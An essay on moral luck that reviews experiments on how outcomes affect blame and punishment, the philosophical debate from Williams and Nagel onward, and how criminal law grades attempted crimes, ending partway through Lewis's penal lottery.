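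However, these participants gave their verdicts first and answered the questions about risk afterwards. Someone who has just condemned Anna might call the accident foreseeable to justify the verdict. The psychologist Mark Alicke has long argued that people blame whoever caused a bad outcome and find the reasons later. Mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it relies on correlations between ratings, and these don't show which judgement came first.

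### Changing the negligence as well as the outcome

A better test is to change how carelessly someone acts and see whether people's verdicts change too. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin did this in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023), using a story that Alicke had used. In the story, Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs. He knows that his wife and daughter are away, so he fetches a weapon, opens his daughter's door, sees a shadow move, and kills a man called Drake. Depending on the version, Drake is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had come to collect some of her things.

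In the first experiment, 300 people, most of them British, read that Garmess used either a gun or a baseball bat. They judged him more harshly when Drake was the boyfriend, by these amounts on scales from 0 to 10.

| Judgment | Total outcome effect | Part that ran through perceived negligence | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 |
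| Wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 (not significant) |

Perceived negligence explains nearly everything here, and it more than explains the effect on blame. People who found Garmess equally negligent blamed him slightly less for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar, which none of the theories being tested predicts.

But a dead burglar is also a bad outcome, and Nobes and colleagues suspected that the contrast had been too weak to reveal a direct effect. So in their second experiment, with 241 people, they had the burglar drop everything and run off unharmed. They also added a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out, which startles Drake into falling down the stairs. The fall kills the boyfriend but not the burglar.

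This time participants rated how severe the outcome was. Each extra point of severity raised punishment by 0.44 points. Of that increase, 0.12 points came through perceived negligence and 0.06 through how far people thought Garmess had caused the outcome. More than half, 0.24 points, was a direct effect of severity. Severity raised blame by 0.35 points in total, but the direct effect, 0.07 points, was not statistically significant.

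People seemed to punish only when they found both negligence and harm. They gave an armed Garmess little punishment if he hurt nobody, however careless they thought him. They also gave an unarmed Garmess little punishment, even when the boyfriend died. In 2022 Nobes and Martin had found a similarly large difference with a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. 79.8% of people wanted her jailed if the pile hid two children, compared with 3.1% if it hid sticks.

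When Garmess was unarmed, whether Drake died had no significant effect on how negligent, blameworthy or punishable participants found him. This is hard for Alicke's theory to explain, because if a death made people want to blame someone and then invent the negligence, it should have done so here too. Participants' ratings of his negligence also depended on his conduct, rising from 1.3 out of 10 when he was unarmed to 5.1 with the bat and 7.0 with the gun. Nobes and colleagues still allow that the influence may run both ways, with a harsh verdict also making the conduct look worse.

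They use these results to reinterpret the welding class story. Cushman's stories don't mention whether Jenny took precautions. Readers who learn that she burned her partner may think that she should have asked the teacher or insisted on gloves. If so, people who blamed Jenny for a burn she didn't foresee were blaming her for carelessness.

### Three ways of reducing hindsight bias

If people blame unlucky agents because hindsight inflates their estimate of the risk, reducing hindsight bias should reduce the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), using ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people, which means they publicly recorded their methods before collecting the data. In the main story, Ms Russel is a strawberry farmer whose pickers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions since, but this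 year she is confident that there will be no flood and spends the money on the pickers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

Kneer and Skoczeń asked about probability first, then negligence, then blame and punishment. This order makes it less likely that people adjusted their earlier answers to fit a verdict, although they could have formed one while reading. Knowing about the flood raised every rating. It increased blame by making people think Ms Russel had more reason to expect a flood, which in turn increased blame mostly by making her seem more negligent. About two-thirds of the effect on punishment was direct.

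They then tried three ways of reducing the bias:

- Estimating first. People estimated the probability of a flood before they learned whether it happened.
- Considering the other ending. People read both endings and then learned which one was real.
- Hearing an expert. People read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

| Method | Outcome effect on blame, without and with the method | Outcome effect on punishment, without and with the method |
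|---|---|---|
| Estimating first | 0.70 and 0.56 | 1.18 and 0.83 |
| Considering the other ending | 0.94 and 0.48 | 1.22 and 0.44 |
| Hearing an expert | 0.70 and 0.38 | 1.18 and 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all this with a story about a man who speeds through an intersection on a normally deserted highway, and pooled the results. Estimating first significantly reduced the outcome effect on punishment, but not on negligence or blame. The other two methods reduced it on all three. Kneer and Skoczeń write that considering the other ending reduced the effect on every measure, but their figures show no significant reduction for recklessness.

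They favour the expert, partly because courts already use such witnesses. After hearing the 5% figure, people gave similar probabilities whether or not the flood came, and found Ms Russel about equally negligent. But they still blamed her more when the flood came. If inflated risk estimates were the whole explanation, this difference should have disappeared too, so outcomes probably have a small direct effect on blame. The expert's testimony may also be less effective than these results suggest. Over half of the participants rated the risk above 5% even after the expert had stated it. It is also odd for a farmer to end up in court over a flood that never happened, so readers of that version may have suspected her of something, which would narrow the gap even without the expert.

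### When an accident is evidence of carelessness

Kneer and Machery call the outcome effect on blame and wrongness a performance error, a judgment that fails to reflect what people really think. They compare it to misreading the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers first reject the sentence as ungrammatical, then see that it means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". Kneer and Machery argue that people who judge Anna alone make a similar mistake, and correct it when they judge her alongside Beth.

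But it isn't always a slip to think worse of someone after an accident. Suppose that on one car journey in ten the driver is careless. Careless drivers crash on one journey in 1,000, and careful drivers on one in 10,000. Then 100,000 journeys will include:

- 10,000 careless journeys, with 10 crashes;
- 90,000 careful journeys, with 9 crashes.

Of the 19 drivers who crash, 10 were careless. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

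P(careless | crash) = (0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.53

An observer who knows only that a driver crashed should therefore raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to about 53%. A safe arrival lowers it only to 9.99%, because nearly everyone arrives safely. The observer can reasonably think worse of the driver who crashed. This is not moral luck, because the observer blames the driver for carelessness, which the driver could control, and should withdraw the blame if a dashboard camera shows careful driving.

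Now suppose the risk is known. A doctor recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance the doctor decided carelessly. The operation is equally dangerous either way. Out of 1,000 such decisions, 300 are careless and lead to 24 deaths, while 700 are careful and lead to 56. Careless decisions make up 24 of the 80 that end in death, which is still 30%, so the death is no evidence of how well the doctor decided.

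Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, make the same distinction with a deck of cards. You learn something about a deck by drawing cards if you don't know how many are red, but you learn nothing about an ordinary deck this way, as long as you put each card back.

Baron and Hershey also tested whether people respect it, in an experiment about the quality of decisions, not their morality. Twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the man survives or dies. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. They saw all the versions, along with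 similar cases, and in 46% of matched pairs they rated the success and the failure equally. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

| Who decided | Year | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
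|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effects were larger in the replication (1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients) than in the original (0.53 and 0.21), though the designs differ, so the sizes are hard to compare. People evidently rate a decision lower because of a bad result even when they know the risk and learn nothing new from the result. A reader would have to doubt strongly that the 8% risk applied to this particular man to justify a gap of 1.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

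It is less clear that people would recognise this as a mistake. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether the outcome should affect how one evaluates the decision. In every group, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that one should definitely take the outcome into account. Only 44 participants said it should not matter, and even they rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones, at 1.71 against 0.96. Some people may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible results that the doctor had to weigh. If not, most of them were following a rule that they accept for decisions, while most people Kneer and Machery asked reject a similar rule for blame.

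### Error or inference?

Anna's case falls between the driver and the doctor. The story describes what she did and believed, but not how likely a two-year-old is to climb into a bath, so readers have to guess. The drowning gives them some evidence, so they can reasonably guess higher.

Kneer and Machery anticipate this argument and reply that negligence depends on the risk when Anna left the room, which later events can't change. This is true, but later events can still be evidence of what the risk was, just as a crash is evidence of how someone was driving. Hedden defends a more general version of this point in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). He imagines a juror who must say how probable a derailment was, given the evidence available beforehand, and who gives a higher figure because she knows that a train derailed. Hedden thinks the juror is usually entitled to do so, because she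 can't be certain that she has weighed the evidence correctly, and the derailment suggests that any mistake she made was to put the probability too low.

Kneer and Skoczeń offer a test that might separate error from inference. If people thought that an outcome should affect estimates of probability, they would give different probabilities for a farmer whose lodgings flooded and a farmer whose lodgings stayed dry, even when they saw both cases. But about 80% gave probabilities for the two farmers that were within five percentage points of each other.

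However, a perfectly rational reader would also give different probabilities after seeing one story and equal probabilities after seeing both, as in the data. The two farmers' situations are identical, so the flood is equally good evidence about the risk each of them faced. Nobes and colleagues explain their own results similarly. When Drake is a burglar, it may never occur to readers that he could have been anyone else. When he is the boyfriend, they realise that Garmess should have checked, and they revise their opinion of Garmess. Anyone who reads both endings learns that Drake could have been either and that Garmess should have checked.

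The expert's success is also ambiguous. Stating a 5% risk should correct a bias, but it also tells a rational reader what the risk is, leaving them nothing to infer from the flood.

The strongest evidence of a real bias comes from a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, which Baron and Hershey describe. Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked them what probability others would give to that ending if they did not know it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. This is hard to defend as inference, because knowing the ending gives people almost no information about what someone who doesn't know it would guess. The outcome effect on blame is therefore probably a mixture of sensible inference and error, in proportions that nobody has measured.

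### Whether the puzzle "does not arise"

Kneer and Machery draw the bolder conclusion that the philosophical puzzle and the challenge it poses to ethics "simply do not arise". If hardly anyone who compares Anna with Beth thinks Anna deserves a worse judgment, there is no widely shared intuition that conflicts with the control principle.

The comparison may not reveal what people think. The two stories differ only in the ending, and each question names both mothers, so participants can easily guess what the researchers want to know. Giving different answers may look inconsistent, and the students who repeated their earlier ratings for Baron and Hershey show how readily people make their answers match. Aiyer and colleagues gave each person a single case partly for these reasons. But the pressure to answer consistently can't be overwhelming, since many of the people who judged Anna and Beth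 equally blameworthy went on to give them different punishments. Besides, philosophers ask their readers to make exactly this comparison.

Punishment is a bigger difficulty. Kneer and Machery set it aside because punishment also serves purposes such as deterrence. But they asked how much punishment each agent "deserves", and 36% of participants in the bath study and 45% in the toymaker study gave different answers for the two agents. Unless these participants were using "deserves" loosely, they believe luck can change what someone deserves, which the control principle denies.

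A philosophical puzzle also probably doesn't disappear just because most people reject one of its premises. Nearly everyone agrees that Achilles will overtake the tortoise, but Zeno's argument that he can't was still worth answering, because each step seemed plausible. Similarly, anyone who finds both the control principle and the harsher verdict on Anna convincing has to reconcile them, even if few people are in that position. Some philosophers also argue for the harsher verdict, and a survey can't refute their arguments.

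The experiments do give philosophers less reason to write that "we" judge unlucky agents more harshly, as if every theory had to accommodate that verdict. If nearly nine people in ten drop it once they see both cases, a philosopher gives up less by rejecting it than Nagel supposed. That favours solving the puzzle by keeping the control principle and giving up the verdict. But this reasoning applies only to resultant luck. None of the participants had to compare a concentration camp officer with someone who would have done the same but never had the opportunity, and it may be harder to call those two equally blameworthy than to say so of Anna and Beth.

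## The painter, the lorry driver and the assassin who missed: is outcome-based blame justified?

Anyone who thinks Anna is no more to blame than Beth has to explain why the drowning doesn't count against Anna. The obvious reason is that she couldn't control it, but she didn't control her upbringing or temperament either, so that reason may excuse far more than bad results. Philosophers have argued about how much it excuses since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published two papers, both called "Moral Luck". Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, thinks that most of the later debate follows Nagel, and that Williams was asking a different question. Nagel's cases are about how much blame an agent deserves, while Williams wanted to know whether luck can put an agent partly beyond moral criticism.

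### Gauguin in Tahiti

Williams's main character is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. He cares about his family and knows they will suffer, but he leaves them for Tahiti because he hopes to become a great painter. He cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice, so if Gauguin turns out to lack the talent, he has no basis for thinking he was right to go.

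Williams thinks no moral rule could have settled the matter before Gauguin left. A rule that lets great artists abandon their families is useless to a man who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule that lets people leave if they are convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable doesn't help, because nobody can say what would make it reasonable.

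Williams thinks only some kinds of failure would prove Gauguin wrong. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he never learns whether he had the talent. If he paints for years and the pictures are poor, he learns that he didn't. Only the second outcome would prove him wrong, because it would show, in Williams's words, "not just" that the project failed "but that he failed". Williams calls bad luck like the injury extrinsic to the project, and bad luck like the lack of talent intrinsic to it.

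Williams is criticising a view of morality that he finds in Kant and in everyday thought, on which moral value is both immune to luck and more important than any other value. This view is consoling because a person with bad health and no money can still be as good as anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* sets out the dilemma that Gauguin's success creates for it. If success justifies him morally, moral value depends on luck. If it justifies him in some other way, and we are glad that he went, then moral value isn't always supreme. Williams doesn't conclude that success makes the desertion morally right, and he allows that the family can go on complaining. In a later postscript, he used "morality" for the system of ideas that resists luck and "ethics" for the wider subject. He can therefore agree that morality in this sense excludes luck, while denying that it matters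 more than everything else.

The usual reply is that whether a decision is justified depends on what the person had reason to believe when making it. As the Internet Encyclopedia points out, if Gauguin had never painted anything and simply felt that he had greatness in him, his choice would have been irrational however well the pictures turned out. Nagel's test is whether people can state a verdict in advance. If the verdict on Gauguin were moral, he could say before leaving that greatness would justify him and that without it his desertion would be unforgivable. Nagel thinks Williams has shown only that Gauguin's deepest feelings about his choice will depend on success, and such feelings need not be moral.

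Lang considers six accounts of what could justify Gauguin and finds problems with them all. On the most refined account, success changes Gauguin's outlook so that he no longer regrets, on balance, what he did. But a painter who failed might also come to feel that the attempt had been worthwhile, and he would then have no more regret than Gauguin. A man can also stop regretting something because he has stopped caring about the people he hurt. Gauguin's case therefore gives weak support to blaming people by results, though that was not Williams's main purpose in using it.

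### The lorry driver

Williams's second case has had more influence on the debate about blame. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) discusses a version in which he is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out. The driver will still feel something that a passenger in the cab will not. Williams calls it agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own actions and which often comes with a wish to make amends. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too readily.

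The philosopher Brian Rosebury proposes a simpler explanation, which the Internet Encyclopedia adopts. Drivers can almost never be sure that they did everything possible. This one might have gone a little slower or had his brakes checked more recently, so it is rational for him to wonder whether he was at fault. That accounts for his self-doubt, but less well for his wish to do something for the child's parents, which he could still have after an inquiry had cleared him completely.

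The feeling doesn't show that results affect blame, whatever explains it. Nagel says the faultless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself with, so this is not yet a case of moral luck. It becomes one if he had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the child's death. He will then blame himself for the death, but if no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect.

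### The regress from results to character

Nagel's legal example is a pair of assailants with the same intentions and motives. One kills his victim, and the other fails because his victim happens to be wearing a bulletproof vest. Nagel isn't arguing that the killer deserves more blame. He observes that people judge the two men differently, that the control principle forbids this, and that anyone who applies the principle consistently will soon have nothing left to judge. Khoury, in his handbook chapter *Moral Luck*, sets out the steps:

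1. Neither assailant controls whether the victim wears a vest, so results can't affect blame. Perhaps people are to blame for their intentions instead.
2. Intentions depend on circumstances. Two judges are equally corrupt, but only one is offered a bribe, and he decides to take it. The other never forms that intention because nobody gives him the chance. Perhaps people are to blame for their characters instead.
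3. Character depends on genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses.
4. Everything a person does has causes outside that person's control, whether or not those causes make it inevitable.

Even the first step is open to doubt, because luck can affect decisions as well as outcomes. Nagel cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who pointed out that a coughing fit can interrupt a decision as easily as an object can deflect a bullet.

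Nagel also considers refusing to take the steps at all. On this view, a murderer is responsible for the murder he committed, whatever would have happened if a bird had flown into the bullet's path. Nagel's only objection is that this doesn't explain why the doubts keep coming back. He thinks they arise because we see people from the inside as doing things, but from the outside their actions look like events with causes and effects like any others, which can be regretted but not blamed. Since he thinks we can't give up either view, he leaves the conflict unresolved. Most later philosophers have tried to reject one of the steps or to show that there is no reason to take the first.

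### The assassin who missed is just as bad

Adam Smith would have accepted the first step of this argument but not the next, because he held that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the "intention or affection of the heart". Philosophers who agree that results don't matter to blame have to explain why the successful killer still seems worse. Part of the explanation may be that outcomes are evidence, since observers rarely know how determined an assailant was, and one who succeeds is somewhat more likely to have been fully committed. But, as with crashes and careless driving, this gives no reason to treat two assailants differently once we know they were equally committed.

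In 2002, Michael Zimmerman offered an explanation that doesn't depend on ignorance. He distinguishes the scope of people's responsibility, meaning the things they are responsible for, from its degree, meaning how blameworthy they are. The killer and the man who failed are both responsible for an attempt, and the killer is also responsible for a death. But Zimmerman holds that they are equally blameworthy, and that degree "counts for everything, scope for nothing". On this view, of the two drunk drivers, Peter is responsible for a girl's death and Hal for a damaged tree, but neither is a worse man or more to blame than the other.

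A thief who steals twice is worse than one who steals once, but the second theft involves a second decision to steal. Peter made no decision that Hal didn't make, so an opponent can't use the thief to argue that being responsible for more bad things makes Peter more to blame.

Zimmerman then follows the regress almost to its end. In one example, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman says there is nothing Georg is to blame for, but that he is just as blameworthy as George because he would freely have killed Henrik if not for something outside his control. He says the same about a Nazi collaborator and a man who would have collaborated if his firm hadn't sent him to Argentina in 1929. Zimmerman stops only at traits so essential to a person that it makes no sense to ask what the same person would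 have done without them.

This is consistent, but very hard to accept. Khoury observes that for nearly any act, good or terrible, there are circumstances in which each of us would freely have done it. Everyone would then be both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, describes a woman who has always lived in a peaceful utopia and so never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would have collaborated if she had lived in Nazi Germany, but few people will think her as culpable as someone who did.

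### Stopping at the will

Khoury himself stops much earlier. He holds that people are fundamentally responsible for their willings, roughly what they try to do, so the assassin who missed is as blameworthy as the one who hit. But he can accept that luck affects blame when it affects what someone wills, as when one judge is offered a bribe and the other isn't. Other philosophers go one step further, to character, and find the two judges equally to blame.

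| Position | Peter and Hal | The judge who took a bribe and the one who would have | The collaborator and the emigrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | Equally to blame | Equally to blame | Equally to blame |
| Character view | Equally to blame | Equally to blame | Depends on whether their characters came to differ |
| Khoury | Equally to blame | The bribed judge is more to blame | The collaborator is more to blame |
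| Hartman | Peter is more to blame | The bribed judge is more to blame | The collaborator is more to blame |

Critics say any such line is arbitrary, because people lack control over things on both sides of it. If results shouldn't count towards blame because people don't control them, circumstances and character shouldn't count either.

Khoury replies that something other than lack of control may rule out results as a basis for blame. He imagines a philosophy student called Ari, who thinks two negligent drivers are equally to blame although only one killed somebody. Ari's professor tells him that he must be relying on the control principle. Ari disagrees. He judges the drivers alike because they were equally negligent, and he settles on a different principle, that nothing external to character can affect blame. This principle rules out the pedestrian's presence in the road as a factor in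 blame but doesn't rule out character, so the regress doesn't extend that far. A principle about the will would work the same way.

The everyday excuses that seem to support the control principle support these rivals equally well. Someone who steps on your toes because she was pushed had no control over it, but she also didn't will it, and it reveals nothing about her character. Robert Hartman, who defends moral luck, objects that a principle about character can't explain why anyone cared about control in the first place. Khoury replies that Hartman assumes control matters to responsibility in some deep way, which is the claim Ari denies.

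That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but Khoury now needs an independent reason to think that blame is about the will. Khoury also has to accept that a man with a brutal childhood may deserve more blame than a luckier man because of what that childhood did to his choices. It is also unclear where the will ends and results begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether "results" include everything that follows the formation of an intention, or only what follows the effort to carry it out. An assassin who sneezes before she can pull the trigger would be as guilty as one who shoots and misses if results include everything after the intention, but perhaps not if they include only what follows the effort.

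Some arguments against blaming people for results don't rely on the control principle. The Encyclopedia describes one from Matt Talbert (2024). Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment. In one case either shot alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation differ on whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first case or the second. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are. He argues that if the size of their contribution doesn't affect their blameworthiness, neither does the death. This is a reason to exclude results from blame but not to exclude character, since we can judge the assassins ruthless without a theory of causation.

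### The killer is worse

Michael Moore accepts that results affect blame. People feel guiltier when they have caused harm, and they resent someone who harms them more than someone who only tries to. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that this conflicts with what we believe about luck, because by "luck" people usually mean something freakish. A gunman's miss is lucky in that sense if a freak gust carries the bullet away, but a hit from close range isn't. The gunman who hits his target controlled his shot in the ordinary sense, even though he didn't control the wind.

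In Michael Otsuka's version, people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. A careful driver who kills a dog is not blameworthy, because there was nothing more he should have done. A reckless driver could have avoided blame by driving properly. Because he took the risk, he can become more blameworthy if it turns out badly, much as a gambler can fairly lose more than he hoped. The rationale for Otsuka's limit is that it protects people from blame they could do nothing to avoid. But one can agree that a reckless driver has no complaint about being blamed for a death and still doubt that he is more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who got home without hitting anyone.

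Hartman's main argument reverses the regress, reasoning from luck in circumstances to luck in results. Three people plan a murder, and each has one chance to fire. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but her bullet hits a bird. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman says that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only her allergies stopped her. If luck in circumstances can make that difference, luck in results should be able to make a similar difference between Off-Target and Bulls-Eye.

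Many people will reject the first comparison and say that Sneezy is just as bad. As the Encyclopedia notes, following Dana Nelkin, the argument then loses its starting premise. Hartman could instead use the collaborator and the emigrant, who more plausibly differ in blame. But they also differ in what they intended and did, while Off-Target and Bulls-Eye don't, so the comparison no longer supports much about results. Eduardo Rivera-López resists the argument differently, accepting moral luck only where people couldn't go on holding anyone responsible without it, which covers circumstances but not results. Hartman thinks this assumes, without argument, that moral luck needs a special justification.

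Everyone who accepts moral luck, including Hartman, has to explain how blame can be fair if it depends on luck. Hartman discusses Gary Watson's response to the murderer Robert Harris, who had an abusive childhood. Watson says that he might have become as vile in the same circumstances, and that this thought makes him feel less entitled to cast blame. Hartman calls this the sparing insight and concedes that it is in tension with any view on which luck can increase what people deserve. Accepting every kind of moral luck removes the need to decide which kinds can affect blame, but it doesn't remove the unfairness that led people to exclude some of them.

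### Equal blame, unequal duties

On Susan Wolf's view, Peter and Hal are equally to blame for driving drunk, but Peter should be more distressed and should try to do something for the girl's parents, while Hal owes his neighbour an apology and perhaps a new tree. She explains this difference by a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, including those one isn't to blame for. It resembles generosity, because people who have it give more than justice requires. Other people who expect Peter to feel worse can easily mistake that expectation for a belief that he is more to blame.

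This fits the lorry driver's case well. He is not to blame, but we would think less of him if he drove on to his next delivery. It also lets people deny that results affect blame while accepting that a death changes something.

Moore objects that if Peter ought to blame himself more than Hal does, we have no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Wolf's best defence is probably the lorry driver, who shows that people can owe something for a death without deserving blame for it. But this defence works only if Peter owes only regret and repair. If he ought to feel guiltier as well, Moore seems to be right, since feeling guiltier means thinking oneself more at fault. Darren Domsky objects that Wolf's description of our reactions is incomplete, because we judge Peter to be worse as well as wanting him to feel worse. Wolf also can't stop the regress with this virtue alone. It explains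 what results change, but she still needs an argument like Khoury's or Talbert's to show that they don't change blame.

### Drivers and assassins may need different answers

Özbe (2026), in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, argues that the drivers and the assassins pose different problems, though nearly everyone in this debate treats them as versions of one. Suppose two drivers text at the wheel and one hits a pedestrian. By texting, both risked becoming more blameworthy if they hurt someone, but the fortunate driver deserves less blame because she neither intended nor caused harm. An assassin who misses did intend harm, and she wasn't even lucky in the everyday sense, because missing was the opposite of what she wanted. Özbe therefore thinks she is as blameworthy as an assassin who kills. On this view, luck reduces blame most in cases of negligence, less in cases of recklessness,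 and least when someone means to do harm.

Nagel thought he saw the opposite pattern, in which culpability is roughly fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose the fault is 2 for texting and 10 for trying to kill, and the seriousness is 1 for a near miss and 5 for a death. The two drivers then score 2 and 10, a gap of 8, and the two assassins score 10 and 50, a gap of 40. Luck would therefore make the most difference to the assassins, whereas in Özbe's pattern it makes the least.

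Özbe's view explains why it is so hard to feel that a failed murderer deserves leniency, but it is weaker on negligence. The idea that the drivers took a moral risk fits people who know that texting while driving is dangerous and do it anyway, which is closer to recklessness. A driver who forgets about his brakes hasn't knowingly taken a risk, yet Özbe gives luck the most influence in cases like his. Anyone persuaded by the control principle will also say that the fortunate driver avoided causing harm by luck.

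### What surveys can settle

Surveys are most directly relevant to arguments that start from what people think. Moore's argument is one of these, and it loses some force if the harsher judgments he wants to explain mostly disappear when people compare the two agents, as Kneer and Machery found for blame. Domsky's objection to Wolf loses force in the same way. Hartman designed his argument about the three would-be murderers to avoid relying on the usual intuitions about results, but it still depends on readers agreeing about Sneezy, and a survey could show whether they do.

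Kneer and Machery's finding is also a problem for Özbe's view, because Anna and the toymaker were careless and meant no harm, and this is where Özbe says luck should matter most. Cushman found that the outcome changed blame by about the same amount whether or not the agent meant harm, which doesn't fit Özbe's pattern either. Özbe could reply that the claim is about what agents deserve, and that most people misjudge what agents deserve.

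A survey can't prove or refute that reply. Nautilus reports a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues in which most people said that moral luck shouldn't count and then let it count in practice. Adam Smith had noticed the same inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether people should change their practice or their principle. Deciding that requires a reason to think that blame is about the will, or about what a person has done to others, and the popularity of either view isn't such a reason.

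Surveys could do more to test philosophers' explanations of why moral luck seems to exist. If Zimmerman is right, people who say that Peter is "responsible for more" should often agree that he is no worse than Hal. If Wolf is right, people should expect more remorse from Anna than from Beth even when they blame the two equally. Kneer and Machery didn't ask about remorse or making amends. In their comparison, the difference in punishment held up best, and a duty to make amends doesn't obviously explain why anyone would want Anna to serve a longer sentence.

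## Attempted murder and an unlucky die: why results are punished

Most of Kneer and Machery's participants blamed lucky and unlucky agents equally, but many still punished them differently. Similarly, several criminal codes grade an attempted crime the same as the completed one, but judges give shorter sentences to people whose attempts fail.

### The law on attempts

The Model Penal Code grades an attempt the same as the crime attempted, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony such as murder is graded as a second-degree felony. A legal commentary, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, quotes the drafters' view that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". Someone who tries to commit a crime has shown that he is dangerous, whether or not he succeeds. That is just as true of someone who attempts murder, so the exception needs another justification.

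American states differ on whether to punish an attempt less than the completed crime. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) puts an attempt in the same class as the full offence, though the original commentary makes an exception for murder. In New York, attempted first-degree murder stays in the highest class of felony, while attempted second-degree murder drops to class B (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 110.05*). *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) lists Oregon's minimum sentences as 25 years for murder and ten for attempted aggravated murder. The minimum for the attempt is less than half as long, even though aggravated murder is a graver crime than murder.

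In England, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* gives most attempts the same maximum penalty as the full offence. For attempted murder the maximum is life imprisonment. A murderer must receive a life sentence, though, and someone who attempts murder usually receives a fixed number of years. The Sentencing Council (2021), which writes guidelines for English judges, set these starting points:

| Type of attempt | Victim permanently disabled or dependent on care | Other serious harm | Less harm or none |
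|---|---|---|---|
| With a firearm, for money, or similar | 35 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| Planned, or with a knife taken to the scene | 30 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| On the spur of the moment | 25 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| In excessive self-defence, or similar | 14 years | 8 years | 5 years |

English law requires an intent to kill for this offence, so everyone in the table tried to kill someone and failed. Within each row, culpability is the same and only the victim's injuries differ. The sentence for a planned attack can be ten years longer because the knife went in a little deeper or the ambulance came late. Injuries make the smallest proportional difference for the worst offenders. Sentences rise by 40% from right to left in the top row and nearly triple in the bottom row. This fits Özbe's view that luck should count for least when the intention is worst, although the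 largest gap in years is 15, for attempts on the spur of the moment.

The punishment is more severe still if the victim dies. According to the Sentencing Council's *Assault/Attempted Murder* (2019), murder with a weapon taken to the scene carries a minimum term of 25 years. The murderer must serve all 25 years before parole is possible, whereas someone with a fixed sentence of 20 years usually leaves prison early.

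Judges make a similar allowance when no guideline covers the attempt. Crimeline's *Michael Morris Wood [2019] EWCA Crim 941* (2019) summarises an appeal by a man convicted of attempting to cause grievous bodily harm after he repeatedly attacked someone who was unconscious or unable to resist. The Court of Appeal accepted the trial judge's starting point of 12 years, taken from the guideline for the full offence, but thought the sentence didn't adequately reflect that the victim had escaped grievous harm.

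Ordinary people seem to want shorter sentences for attempts. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), the law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley asked members of the public to sentence offenders in short stories, and compared their answers with the Model Penal Code. The participants punished attempts less than completed crimes. Robinson and Darley argue that people lose respect for a criminal code that departs too far from their sense of justice. That is a practical reason to keep punishing attempts less, but it doesn't show that the public is right.

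### Lewis's penal lottery

The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), looked for a reason that would make it just to punish successful attempts more heavily than failed ones. In his example, two men, Dee and Dum, each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill, but only Dee hits. They are equally wicked, they put their victims in equal danger, and both might do it again. A heavier penalty for success can't deter success in particular, because nobody who shoots to kill makes a separate decision about whether to hit.

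Lewis considers several justifications and rejects them all. One is that Dum needs a reason not to try again, and he has one only if murder carries a harsher penalty than the one he already faces. Lewis replies that courts could punish two attempts more severely than one, whatever their results.

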